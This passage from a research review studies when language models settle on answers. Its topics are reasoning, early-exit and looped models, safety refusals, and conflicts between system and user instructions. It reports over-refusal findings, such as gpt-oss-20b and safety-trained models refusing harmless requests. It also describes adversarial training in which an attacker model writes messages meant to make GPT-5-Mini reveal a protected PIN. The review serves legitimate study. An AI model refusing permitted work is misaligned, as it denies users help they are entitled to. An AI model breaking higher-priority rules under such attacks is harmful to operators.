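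This objection applies mostly to probes in the middle of the reasoning, where the model is discussing candidate answers. It applies less to the probes that Cox and colleagues placed before the reasoning, because the text that follows usually doesn't begin with the answer. Scalena and colleagues located their boundary by making the model answer, so its position doesn't depend on a probe, although their method for stopping early does depend on one.

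Han and colleagues also found a counterexample on general-knowledge questions with lettered options. A different probe read the final answer from Qwen3-8B much better than the next letter, with accuracy 63 percentage points above its baseline for the final answer and 23 for the next letter. Accuracy for the final answer was already 40 points above the baseline before the model had mentioned any letter. The model, task, probe and positions all differ from the puzzle experiment, so it isn't clear what reversed the result. One plausible reason is that the puzzles had no early answer to find, since the probe on Qwen3.5-4B was at chance before the reasoning. A question about the capital of Egypt seems closer to the general-knowledge test than to the puzzles.

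### Answers that disappear and return

Accuracy can also drop temporarily during reasoning. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, had Olmo-3-7B models from three stages of post-training add numbers with four or six digits, and interrupted their reasoning at successive points to ask for the sum. The models were often correct before they began reasoning, much less often after the first few steps, and correct again near the end.

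Halfway through the reasoning, between 0 and 18.8 percent of runs had a correct answer that stayed correct at every later check, depending on which checkpoint wrote the reasoning and which one answered. After 80 percent, the range was 0 to 44.4 percent.

Dalton used a stricter criterion, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the commitment boundary. A stable wrong answer never qualifies, and one incorrect answer restarts the count. Even at the end of the reasoning, only 40.0 to 84.4 percent of runs qualified. Scalena and colleagues left out every run in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which would exclude runs where the right answer disappears and comes back. They also required confidence in the correct answer to rise by at least 0.5 between the start and the end. Their boundary therefore describes questions that the model needs to reason about,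 and it may be quite different when an answer is available from the beginning.

Interrupting a model's reasoning can also cause some of the instability being measured. A model that has just worked out one column of a sum may give that partial result if it is interrupted and asked for an answer. Dalton cautions that the resulting drop in accuracy doesn't mean the model lost information about the full sum.

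### New information during the reasoning

To find a commitment point, researchers have to supply new information while the model is still writing. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, did this with Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b, Magistral Small and other models. They gave each model a mathematics or programming problem, then inserted an update that changed the problem, such as a new value for a quantity, 10 to 90 percent of the way through its original reasoning. Accuracy fell by up to 60 percent when the update came late.

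The apparent commitment often came from the models doubting the update rather than being unable to use it. At one interruption point, 30 percent of the way through the reasoning, such doubt accounted for roughly 80 percent of the errors after updates. Wu and colleagues then added a sentence, in the model's own voice, stating that it had verified that the update came from the user. This eliminated the problem on two easier sets of mathematics questions, even though the update arrived just as late, so the models can't have passed a commitment point on those sets.

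On competition mathematics and programming, the added sentence helped but didn't close the gap. Some models may have passed a commitment point before the late updates arrived, or the models may have had trouble reworking a long solution. On programming problems, gpt-oss-20b did about equally well with early and late updates, which doesn't fit a general rule that models stop responding to updates as their reasoning goes on.

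In a different kind of intervention, Scalena and colleagues changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition problems. Altering half of the numbers after the boundary changed 28 percent of the answers, so the later text still had some effect, even if much of it is redundant. Altering half of the numbers up to the boundary changed 73 percent of the answers. This comparison may somewhat overstate the importance of the earlier text, because in the second test the researchers also removed everything after the boundary, including any sentences that might have corrected the errors.

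### Does memory supply the early answer?

In a conflict item, a leaning that appears before the written reasoning could come from the prompt or from the learned answer. By the time the model writes its first word of reasoning, every layer has already processed the whole prompt, including the note about Beirut. In the tool experiments, the prompt listed the available tools, so the early decision could reflect that list as well as habits from training.

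*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) contains the closest test of a learned default against a fact in the prompt. Jo told Qwen3-8B that someone wanted to wash a car at a car wash 100 meters away, and asked whether to walk or drive. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving in 10. Nine of those 10 were runs with reasoning switched on.

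Jo then examined 22 of these runs with a second model trained to answer questions about another model's internal states. Based on the states just before the recommendation, the second model answered "walk" for 15 runs, including five of the six that ended in a recommendation to drive. On unrelated text, it chose "walk" only 17 percent of the time. Jo suggests that walking is the default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it at a late stage.

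That pattern fits the idea that memory supplied the early answer and the prompt later reversed it, but six runs are very few. Even when given the states at the recommendation itself, the readout identified "drive" in only three of those six, so it may have missed earlier switches. The short distance in the prompt also encourages walking, so the leaning toward it isn't purely a learned answer.

In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) had eight models answer 200 factual questions with a contradicting document in the prompt. For the obscure questions, the study compared two prompts, one that included the model's own earlier answer and one that told it to rely on its own knowledge. In 71 cases, a model followed the document under one prompt and rejected it under the other. The reasoning in these pairs was almost as similar (0.784) as in pairs with the same answer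 (0.817), while the similarity score for unrelated questions was 0.140. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled both times that Tsutomu Seki discovered a comet and taught guitar, but it accepted the document's claim that he was a politician only once.

A reader would struggle to tell from such reasoning when the model chose between the prompt and what it learned in training. But a reversal in the last sentence barely changes similarity measured over a whole passage, so the result doesn't show that the answer was fixed before the reasoning began. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) also gave models conflict items and scored whether their answers or reasoning pointed out the conflict, but it didn't measure when the models settled it.

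No published experiment appears to track the learned answer and the context answer through written reasoning on the same conflict item. Researchers could do this with the log-odds $\delta$. After confirming that a model has learned Cairo, they could record $\delta$ after every sentence of reasoning, once with the note in the prompt and once with unrelated text of the same length. They would need several wordings for the stop-now question. If $\delta$ favors Cairo at first with both prompts and moves toward Beirut only with the note, the early leaning probably comes from memory. If $\delta$ favors Beirut before the first sentence, the note prevailed before the model wrote anything.

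To test whether a model reverses its answer because it reads the note again later, researchers could block attention to the note from different points in the reasoning onward. The model might still switch to Beirut after the block because it had already copied the name into its own text or carried it forward in its internal states. A separate test would insert a retraction of the note at different points, each time with the same sentence vouching for the retraction. Without that sentence, researchers couldn't tell whether a retraction failed because the model treated it as unreliable or because it came too late.

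## Trading computation for accuracy

Written reasoning, extra layers and repeated passes all spend more computation on a question before the model answers it. Psychologists describe what people gain from extra time with a speed-accuracy curve:

$$d'(t) = \lambda\left(1 - e^{-\beta(t-\delta)}\right) \quad \text{for } t > \delta$$

Here $t$ is the time since the stimulus appeared, and $d'$ ("d-prime") measures how well a person can tell two kinds of stimulus apart, where zero means they are guessing. Performance stays at zero until the onset $\delta$, then rises at a rate $\beta$ toward the ceiling $\lambda$. The table shows how each of these three parameters affects an invented curve.

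| Curve | $d'$ at 0.5 seconds | At 1 second | At 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline ($\delta = 0.3$, $\beta = 4$, $\lambda = 3$) | 1.65 | 2.82 | 3.00 |
| Later onset ($\delta = 0.4$) | 0.99 | 2.73 | 3.00 |
| Slower rise ($\beta = 2$) | 0.99 | 2.26 | 2.90 |
| Lower ceiling ($\lambda = 1.8$) | 0.99 | 1.69 | 1.80 |

A single measurement at half a second can't distinguish the last three curves. With more time, the late onset hardly matters, but the low ceiling remains. More computation should therefore make up for a note in the prompt taking effect late, but it won't help if the note's influence levels off too low, as the unattended color's does in the Stroop network of Cohen and colleagues.

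Waiting longer moves a person along their curve, while practice may give them a better curve, with a higher $d'$ at every $t$. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to control the response time. *SATBench* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2022) had 148 people sort pictures into 16 categories and answer at a beep, which came 0.5 to 1.5 seconds after the picture. When people choose when to answer, they take longer on harder pictures, so slow answers can be less accurate even though more time improves accuracy.

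### Better discrimination or a different preference

A model might refuse more harmful requests because it recognizes them better, or because it refuses more of everything. Signal detection theory, the source of $d'$, separates these explanations. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, $F$ the share of harmless requests that it refuses, and $z$ the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Then

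$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

The criterion $c$ measures preference, and a negative value means that the model leans toward refusing.

These measures can also distinguish a head start from a steady pull. Suppose harmful requests move the decision variable toward refusing with a drift of $v$, and harmless ones move it toward complying at the same rate. The model also has a bias toward refusing, which is either a head start $x_0$ or an extra drift $b$. At a deadline $T$, with noise of size 1,

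$$d' = 2v\sqrt{T}, \qquad c = -\frac{x_0}{\sqrt{T}} - b\sqrt{T}$$

More time improves discrimination equally whether the bias is applied only at the start or throughout, but the bias's effect fades in the first case and grows in the second. The refusal rates below are for $v = 0.5$ and a bias of 0.7.

| Bias toward refusing | Deadline | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
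| Either kind | 1 | 88% | 58% |
| Head start | 4 | 91% | 26% |
| Steady pull | 4 | 99% | 66% |

Refusals of harmful requests rise either way, so the test needs harmless requests to show which bias the model has. Similarly, a study of conflict items that uses only false notes can't show whether extra computation makes a model better at distinguishing true notes from false ones or just less likely to accept any note.

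### Models that stop when they are confident

A standard transformer runs every layer before producing an answer, but an early-exit model can stop sooner if its confidence is high enough. After each layer, the model's current state is converted into probabilities for the possible answers. If the highest probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.9, the model outputs that answer and skips the remaining layers. Otherwise, it runs the next layer. If it reaches the last layer, it outputs an answer regardless of its confidence.

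With two possible answers, a threshold of 0.9 corresponds to boundaries at log-odds of ±2.2. Suppose the log-odds are −3 after layer 12, which gives Cairo a probability of 95 percent, and the note about Beirut adds 5 at layer 18. The full model ends at +2 and answers Beirut. With a threshold of 0.9, the model stops at layer 12 and answers Cairo, but with a threshold of 0.99 it continues past layer 12 and answers Beirut.

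An early exit can also affect later tokens. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) points out that the skipped layers never compute their states for the token that exited early, so the program has to fill in substitutes.

Ordinary models offer little room for stopping early. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) tested an idealized rule that compares each layer's output with the final one. On a general knowledge test, with an accuracy loss of at most about 5 points, the rule could skip 4.7 percent of the layers in Llama 2 7B but only 0.2 percent in Llama 3 8B and 0.1 percent in Qwen3-8B. Among the newer models, gpt-oss-20b was the exception, at 7.3 percent. They didn't test conflict items, but the small numbers fit the evidence that answers often become readable only late in the network.

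*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of early exit on conflicting information. Four Llama models did classification tasks, such as judging sentiment or detecting hate speech, using prompts whose worked examples had either correct or incorrect labels. When the labels were incorrect, accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer and then fell. On most tasks, and over a broad range of thresholds, stopping early gave better results than running every layer.

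The examples in the prompt seem to gain influence steadily as the later layers run, which helps if they are correct and hurts if they aren't. If so, the threshold partly controls how much the prompt affects the output. That isn't its only effect, because on some tasks certain thresholds kept at least 95 percent of the gain from correct examples and still outperformed the full model on incorrect ones.

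Wynn and colleagues also added a fallback. If no layer reaches the threshold, the model answers again without the context. In a question-answering test with a different model, T5-Large, it fell back on 3.0 percent of questions with a misleading passage and 0.9 percent of those with a helpful one. To choose the threshold, they measured how much worse the model did with the context than without it, and kept the average loss below a set limit. (They warn that a limit on the average doesn't protect against the worst prompts.)

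Wynn and colleagues had to forbid exits in the first half of the layers, because the models were often confident in wrong answers there and would have stopped on them. The experiments also fall short as a test of timing, because they didn't confirm the learned answer to each question before contradicting it, and they varied when the model stopped but not when the context took effect. Stopping early would lower accuracy in the same way whether information from the context arrived late or the late layers were stronger.

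### Models that can run longer

A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, applies the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. Because every pass uses the same weights, a loop is a more uniform unit of time than a layer. An experimenter can also vary the amount of computation while holding the weights fixed, which isn't possible when comparing models of different depths. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced the Ouro models, found that looping leaves the amount of stored knowledge almost unchanged.

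The designs differ in what information each pass receives. According to *Looped Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, the Huginn model receives a fixed representation of the original input at every pass. Other models use only the state from the previous pass.

*Learning from Recurrence* (Chen, Elsdon and Goksen, 2026) converted a one-billion-parameter OLMo model into a looped one. The looped model solved 40.9 percent of grade-school math problems after one pass and 56.2 percent after four. The most likely next token stayed the same through all four passes at 95.6 percent of positions, and when it changed, the new token had nearly always been among the first pass's top five. So the extra passes mostly reweighted candidates that were already plausible. A few changed tokens can still change the course of a solution a hundred tokens long.

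Using four passes instead of one improves accuracy but takes more computation. Chen and colleagues then improved accuracy without adding passes. They trained the shared block, through a single pass, to reproduce the solutions that the model had written with four. Accuracy rose to 48.5 percent with one pass and 62.7 percent with four.

Some looped models can vary how many loops they run. Ouro, for example, has a small trained component called the gate, which estimates after each loop the probability of stopping there (*Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, 2026). The last loop gets the remaining probability. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports average stopping probabilities of 0.03, 0.14, 0.34 and 0.49 over Ouro's four loops. If a token had exactly these values and the model stopped once their sum passed 0.5, it would stop after the third loop, where the sum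 is 0.51.

*CHASE* (2026) notes that the standard Ouro gate still runs all four loops and then takes the output from an earlier one. This saves no time, but it acts as a boundary for the token being processed, because the later loops can't change the output.

Choosing the depth for each token also gives a better tradeoff between computation and accuracy than using one depth for all tokens. In *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026), it gave higher accuracy on math problems at every average depth, for both Ouro and Huginn.

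*Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) describes how running extra loops past a model's trained depth can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Stopping as soon as the answer is correct can also fail. The paper examines a recurrent network that solves mazes pixel by pixel and never loses a solution once it has one. Freezing each pixel when its answer first became correct left all 32 test mazes unsolved, while freezing it four iterations later solved all 32. The earlier freeze probably failed because neighboring pixels still depended on something from the frozen pixel's state.

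None of these experiments put the prompt in conflict with a learned fact. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) come closest to addressing half of the problem by measuring when learned facts emerge. They trained small looped models on biographies of 20,000, 50,000 or 100,000 invented people, then measured how much of each fact a trained readout could recover after every loop. In models with eight loops, the readout reached 95 percent of its final level after about 48, 69 and 84 percent of the loops, respectively. The final level was almost the same in all three, so storing more facts would delay the rise of a speed-accuracy curve without lowering its maximum.

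How much a model retrieves in each loop depends on how it was trained. The eight-loop models needed 1.8 to 1.9 times as many loops as the four-loop models to reach the same level, so models seem to spread retrieval over however many loops they trained with. When Massoli and colleagues trained the models to give the right answer after every loop instead of only the last, nearly all of the information was readable after the first.

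So the same learned fact could act as a steady pull or a head start, depending on training. In the first kind of model, support for Cairo might keep growing as the loops run. In the second, it might be complete before a note about Beirut has much effect. This is only a prediction, because readability doesn't show how strongly a fact affects the output. Recording the log-odds after every loop, in prompts without the note, would test it.

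### Layers and human response times

Vision research compares models with people more directly than language research does. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, showed people two views of one object and one view of another, and asked which image was the odd one out. They also found the earliest layer of a 24-layer vision transformer from which the correct image remained the top choice. The later that layer, the longer people took to answer, by about 31 milliseconds per layer (correlation 0.80).

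That figure comes from averages over groups of trials, which removes most of the noise. After controlling for the model's confidence, the correlation was 0.16. It must come from far more data points, since its reported significance would be impossible with 19 groups, so controlling for confidence doesn't explain the whole drop. Bonnen and colleagues caution that people move their eyes during the task while the model makes a single pass, and that the match may only reflect item difficulty.

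A network can also learn to compute for longer on some inputs. In *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026) trained a recurrent vision network with a penalty for every step. The network took more steps when something covered part of the image, and its time per image partly tracked human response times even after the researchers controlled for difficulty. Neither study involved two sources that disagreed.

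### Reasoning effort and refusals

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, measured both kinds of error: complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. They sampled 32 responses to each request from four reasoning models, with and without written reasoning, and recorded whether most of the responses were refusals. The result was the same with and without reasoning for between 70 and 97 percent of the requests. Among the requests where reasoning changed the result, no model improved on both harmful and harmless ones. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply too much, while gpt-oss-20b tended to refuse too much.

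An initial bias alone doesn't predict this, because reasoning that gathered evidence about the request should outweigh the bias and reduce both kinds of error. A bias that persists throughout reasoning fits better, toward complying in three models and toward refusing in the fourth. But the comparison has only two points, reasoning on and reasoning off, and these may differ in more than the amount of computation because models learn the two modes from different training examples.

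The decision also seems to form early. A probe on the first token of the reasoning predicted whether the model would refuse, with scores of 0.84 to 0.95, where guessing gives 0.5. Ri and colleagues also cut the reasoning short at several points and sampled eight final responses from each. The eight mostly agreed even after only a fifth of the reasoning. They conclude that later reasoning rarely changes the outcome. Agreement within each set of eight doesn't quite show this, since all eight could comply at one point and refuse at a later one.

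They also tested methods that should make models reason more carefully about safety. Most of these lowered one kind of error and raised the other. The table applies the formulas for $d'$ and $c$ to three of their results.

| Model and training method | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Discrimination ($d'$) | Preference ($c$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe | 86.9% → 30.9% | 6.0% → 44.6% | 0.43 → 0.63 | 1.34 → −0.18 |
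| Olmo-3-7B-Think, RAPO | 70.6% → 17.7% | 21.2% → 49.9% | 0.26 → 0.93 | 0.67 → −0.46 |
| gpt-oss-20b, STAR-1 | 26.5% → 71.7% | 44.9% → 14.8% | 0.76 → 0.47 | −0.25 → 0.81 |

Preference moved by more than a full unit in all three. Discrimination changed less, though in the Olmo model it more than tripled. So the conclusion that these methods only trade one error for the other is a little too strong. A model can become better at telling requests apart and still refuse more harmless ones, if its preference shifts at the same time. (All of these $d'$ values are low, partly because the researchers chose harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.)

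Reasoning looks much more helpful in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models refuse harmful requests that they have to infer from scattered information. For gpt-oss-120b, the share of safe responses rose from 27.0 percent at low effort to 64.6 percent at medium and 80.4 percent at high.

The first of these figures is probably too low. At low effort, the share was 72 percent in prompts without filler text and 12 percent in the longest prompts, so the average across the three lengths would be 28 percent even if the share at the third were zero. High effort clearly improved the share at both lengths, to 92 percent without filler and 63 percent in the longest prompts.

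The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, the model has to assemble the request before it can recognize it as harmful, so useful evidence appears late and reasoning at low effort may stop too soon. Their analysis of the smaller gpt-oss-20b's reasoning supports this. With prompts of 16,000 tokens, it failed to recognize the harm in 72.7 percent of responses at low effort and 13.0 percent at high effort. Most of the requests in the study by Ri and colleagues can be recognized from the prompt itself, so reasoning has less to add.

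A growing preference for refusing could also explain part of the increase, especially since Ri and colleagues found that reasoning pushed gpt-oss-20b toward refusing. Fu and colleagues gave this model harmless versions of the task, and it answered 95 to 100 percent of them correctly when it had to combine information. But they compared effort levels only on harmful requests, where either a head start or a steady pull would raise refusals.

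### When more reasoning loses the right answer

Zhou and colleagues, who split changes in the stop-now answer's chance of being right ($\pi_t$) into drift and surprise, used this split to measure harmful overthinking. If $\Phi_t$ is the chance that the final answer will be right, then

$$\pi_t - \Phi_t = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s\ge t} b_s\Big]$$

The gap depends only on the remaining drift $b_s$. If an immediate answer has a 75 percent chance of being right and the final answer only 50 percent, the remaining drift is −25 points and the model should stop. If the immediate answer has a 25 percent chance instead, the remaining drift is +25 points and the model should continue. A probe that predicts only the final result outputs 50 percent in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

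Accuracy often falls as reasoning gets longer, but this can happen without any answer getting worse. Suppose three of four runs currently have the right answer, and two of those three finish. Accuracy among the unfinished runs drops from 75 to 50 percent, although no answer has changed. Experiments with people avoid this problem by using a beep to tell participants when to answer.

Following the same runs over time removes the effect of finished runs leaving the group. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the unfinished runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell by 8.3 points. Accuracy rose by 8.5 points in the runs that continued, but the loss of finished runs lowered the average by 16.8. The pattern was similar in a 7-billion-parameter model, where continuing runs improved by 20.0 points.

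A model can lose a correct answer by continuing. Zhou and colleagues found 379 points at which the smaller model already had the right answer, and let it continue four times from each. Accuracy could only fall from there, and it fell by 3.6 percentage points on average. At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the right answer. A perfect stopping rule, with access to the correct answers, would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points in the smaller model and 2.5 in the larger one. None of the practical rules they tried improved accuracy while using fewer tokens.

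In a separate test with eight new runs on each of 367 problems, ten problems accounted for 40 percent of the cases in which the model lost a correct answer. A steady pull toward a wrong answer on a few problems would produce this pattern, while a head start that fades can't explain why longer reasoning makes those answers worse. Luck could also explain the pattern, because an early correct guess on a problem the model usually gets wrong would tend to disappear once it worked through the problem. To tell whether the cause is a steady pull or luck, researchers would have to measure which answer the model favors before it starts reasoning, and Zhou and colleagues tracked only whether its answers were correct.

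## Conflicts between instructions of different authority

Two instructions in a prompt can conflict even when the model has learned no correct answer in training. For example, a company might instruct its chatbot to answer only in English, and a customer might then ask it to answer in French. No fact the model has learned makes either language correct, but training does give it a tendency to follow one party's instructions over the other's.

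In the Egypt example, the model has to retrieve Cairo from its weights while the note's information moves to the question. When two instructions in the prompt conflict, the tokens of both are present from the first layer, so neither is obviously available earlier. A delay could still arise if the final position reads one instruction in later layers than the other, or if the model identifies who wrote an instruction only after it has begun to act on it.

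### Ranking the sources

The usual policy is the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's version, which has four levels. The system message comes from the model's provider and ranks highest. Below it are the developer message, from whoever builds an application with the model, the user message, and tool messages, which hold material such as search results. (Many models have no developer level, so the application's builder writes the system message.)

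Let $C_i$ be the set of responses that the instructions at level $i$ allow, and $B_0$ the set of all possible responses. Starting from the top level, the allowed set shrinks according to

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1}\cap C_i \neq \varnothing\\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the system message requires English and the user wants bullet points, the model should write bullet points in English. If the user wants French, no response can satisfy both instructions, so the model should follow the system message and write in English.

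Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to follow this policy with reinforcement learning. Each task has a fixed high-priority instruction, such as never revealing a PIN, and a short program that checks whether a response obeys it. A second model writes the lower-priority message. It tries a message on GPT-5-Mini and revises it based on whether the response broke the rule, until it stops or runs out of attempts. GPT-5-Mini then answers the final version several times and gets a reward for each response that passes the check.

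A model could earn many of these rewards by refusing whenever it sees a password. The researchers therefore added harmless tasks that look forbidden, and counted a refusal on them as a failure. On a separate test, accuracy rose from 84 to 95 percent for conflicts between system and user instructions, but stayed at 86 percent for conflicts between system and developer instructions.

Models can also learn to favor the higher-authority instruction from examples that look nothing like ordinary use. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) built 9,544 puzzles in which two messages each contain an instruction to process the other. For example, the system instruction is to put the user's message inside XML tags, and the user instruction is to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The researchers trained two models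 to prefer the response that carries out the system instruction.

They then tested the models on translation, tool use, access rules and other tasks that the puzzles didn't cover. The ratio of performance under conflict to performance without one rose by 34.3 percentage points in Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 in Gemma4-12B. The models evidently learned something general about which message sets the task and which is only material to work on. The tests didn't include attackers who adapt to the trained models.

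### When the system and the user disagree

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as writing in the past tense and writing in the present tense. All eight models followed either instruction at least 94 percent of the time when given only that one. When the system message contained one instruction and the user's message contained the other, the rate at which models followed the system message ranged from 10 to 96 percent across models.

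A high rate of following the system message doesn't show that a model gives it priority, since the model might just favor whichever instruction comes first. As a control, the researchers put both instructions into one user message and measured how often the model followed the first. They subtracted this rate from the rate at which it followed the same instruction in the system message. The difference was 45 percentage points for Gemma-4-31B and about 20 for gpt-oss-20b and Gemma-4-E4B. It was close to zero for two other models. One of these, Gemma-3-27B, has no separate system role and receives the system text as part of the user's message.

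For Qwen2.5-7B and two Llama models, the difference was between −15 and −29 points. Balp-Straffon and colleagues call these models anti-hierarchy. I think that label is premature, because moving an instruction into the system message changes its authority and also splits the two instructions between separate messages.

### Recency and authority

In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) varied these factors separately. They had Claude Opus 5 write 1,080 scenarios for AI agents, for example with conflicting instructions about which tool to call first, and collected about 1.89 million replies from 14 open models. The table gives the range within each model family, with and without written reasoning. The percentages are shares of the replies that followed one of the conflicting instructions. The operator is the company that runs the agent, and its instruction is in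 the system message (the developer message for gpt-oss).

| Share of replies | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two lines wins, same message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| First of two lines wins, separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| Operator's line wins when it comes first | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |
| Gain from moving the operator's line to the end | 20–48 points | Not possible | 12–20 points |

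The first two rows involve only a user's line and a saved note, not the system role. Splitting the two lines between messages still cut the first line's share by 20 to 61 points. Such a split could therefore produce the negative differences that Balp-Straffon and colleagues found, even if the system role has no effect on the model. This remains a conjecture, because Laddha and colleagues didn't test Qwen2.5-7B or the two Llama models.

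Much of Qwen 3's failure to follow the operator's instruction in a conflict comes from its tendency to follow the latest message. The operator's instruction normally comes first, and Qwen 3 follows it far more often when the same words are moved to the end. Recency doesn't explain everything, because even with the operator's instruction at the end, only 3 of the 10 combinations of Qwen 3 model and reasoning mode followed it most of the time.

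In gpt-oss, authority has an effect of its own. When the operator's line came last, it won about 88 percent of the time as a real developer message, but only 54 to 63 percent as the same labeled text in a user message. Position and wording were identical in the two cases. (The shares for gpt-oss leave out many replies in which it took no action. If those count, the operator's line wins 35 or 51 percent of the time when it comes first, depending on the model.)

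The system role can also weaken an operator's instruction. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, every model followed an operator's opening instruction less often as a real system message than as labeled user text. The tool descriptions may be the cause, because these models' chat formats put them in the system message too, and the disadvantage disappeared in formatting tasks, which need no tools.

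As with the last letters in the counting task, a preference for the latest message is an effect of text order and doesn't show that layer order matters. Written reasoning, which gives the model more passes to use an early instruction, had no consistent effect on the operator's share, raising it in four of five Qwen 3 models and lowering it in five of seven Qwen 3.5 models. Reasoning helped more when the prompt gave every instruction a priority number and included a rule for using the numbers. In the largest Qwen 3.5 model, the share of replies that followed the rule rose from 76 to 95 percent.

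### An outcome readable before the first word

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also trained probes on the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B, the model that followed the system only 10 percent of the time, at the last token of the prompt. The best probe predicted whether the response would follow the system or the user with 97 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A classifier given only surface features, such as the kind of conflict and the style of the wording, reached 80 percent, so the state contains a good deal of information about the outcome that these features don't provide.

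The best probe used layer 26 of 32, where the model may already be computing its first word. One of the conflicts is whether to begin with "Hello" or "Greetings", so predicting which instruction wins there means predicting the first word. Han and colleagues showed that a probe can easily pick up upcoming text instead of a decision, and this probe may do the same.

In an earlier study of the same model, *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) found the signal much lower in the network. Zeng trained probes on every layer to predict whether the response would obey the system, the user or neither. The probes' performance rose sharply through the early layers and leveled off around layer 10. This is earlier than in factual conflicts, where the two answers usually separate only in the second half of the network.

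The probe results don't establish that the model settles the conflict by layer 10. The probes read the final position, which first has to take in information from the rest of the prompt. Once the state there encodes the type of conflict, such as one about word counts, a probe can predict the side that usually wins conflicts of that type. Zeng had no baseline for surface features, so the steep rise may partly reflect when information about the type of conflict reaches the final position.

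To test whether such a signal affects behavior, Balp-Straffon and colleagues added directions to the residual stream at layer 12 while the model generated text. On four of the conflicts, adding the average of four probe directions, one for each conflict, raised the rate of following the system instruction from 13 to 53 percent. Adding the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it to only 16 percent and caused refusals and repetition.

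The averaged direction worked in six of the eight combinations of conflict and role, and barely worked in the other two. Some of the successes are doubtful. In one example, the system message required the present tense, the steered model wrote in the future tense, and the checking program accepted the output because it contained no past tense.

### Turning up the system message

A more direct test of weighting is to make the system's instruction count for more without moving it. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, did this by changing what attention heads copy from each message. A head's output is a weighted mix of value vectors, one for each earlier token:

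$$o = \sum_t \alpha_t\, m_t\, v_t$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the attention that token $t$ gets and $v_t$ is its value vector. The multiplier $m_t$ is normally 1. The researchers found the heads where the user's instruction contributed more to the next word than the system's did. In those heads, they set $m_t$ to 3.5 for tokens in the system's instruction and 0.25 for tokens in the user's.

The three models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, had followed the system message in 4 to 18 percent of conflicts. With the new multipliers, they followed it in 70 to 92 percent. With "You must always follow this constraint." added to the system message instead, they followed it in at most 32 percent. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing only the heads that the method had not selected left the rate at 5 to 16 percent, so the improvement depends on which heads are changed.

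The effect also grew with the strength of the rescaling. In a simpler version that rescales whole messages, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message 7 percent of the time with no rescaling and 43 percent with only the system's multiplier raised. Lowering the user's multiplier increased the rate to 61 percent at 0.75 and 83 percent at 0.25. But users' messages also contain the task, and at the strongest setting the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 66 to 58 percent.

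The amount of attention a message gets may be a poor guide to its influence. *HIPO* (2026) introduces a training method that treats the system prompt as a constraint on the response. In its analysis of 200 prompts, the system message received 82.2 percent of the attention at the start of the response before training and 82.7 percent afterward. The training doesn't seem to work mainly by increasing attention to the system message, though an average could hide large changes in a few heads.

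Safety system prompts also seem to act mostly on a model's preferences. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same harmful and harmless requests under system prompts with different priorities. From the refusals, they computed $d'$, which measures how well a model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, and the criterion $c$, which measures its bias toward or against refusing. The kind of prompt explained 29 percent of the variance in $c$ left over after accounting for other factors, compared with 8 percent for $d'$. All 13 models were more inclined to refuse under prompts that prioritized refusing than under prompts that prioritized answering, though three of them were tested on only about 30 requests. Because the study didn't vary the amount of computation, it can't show whether the prompt favors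 refusal only at the start of the computation or steadily throughout it.

### Finding, ranking and carrying out instructions

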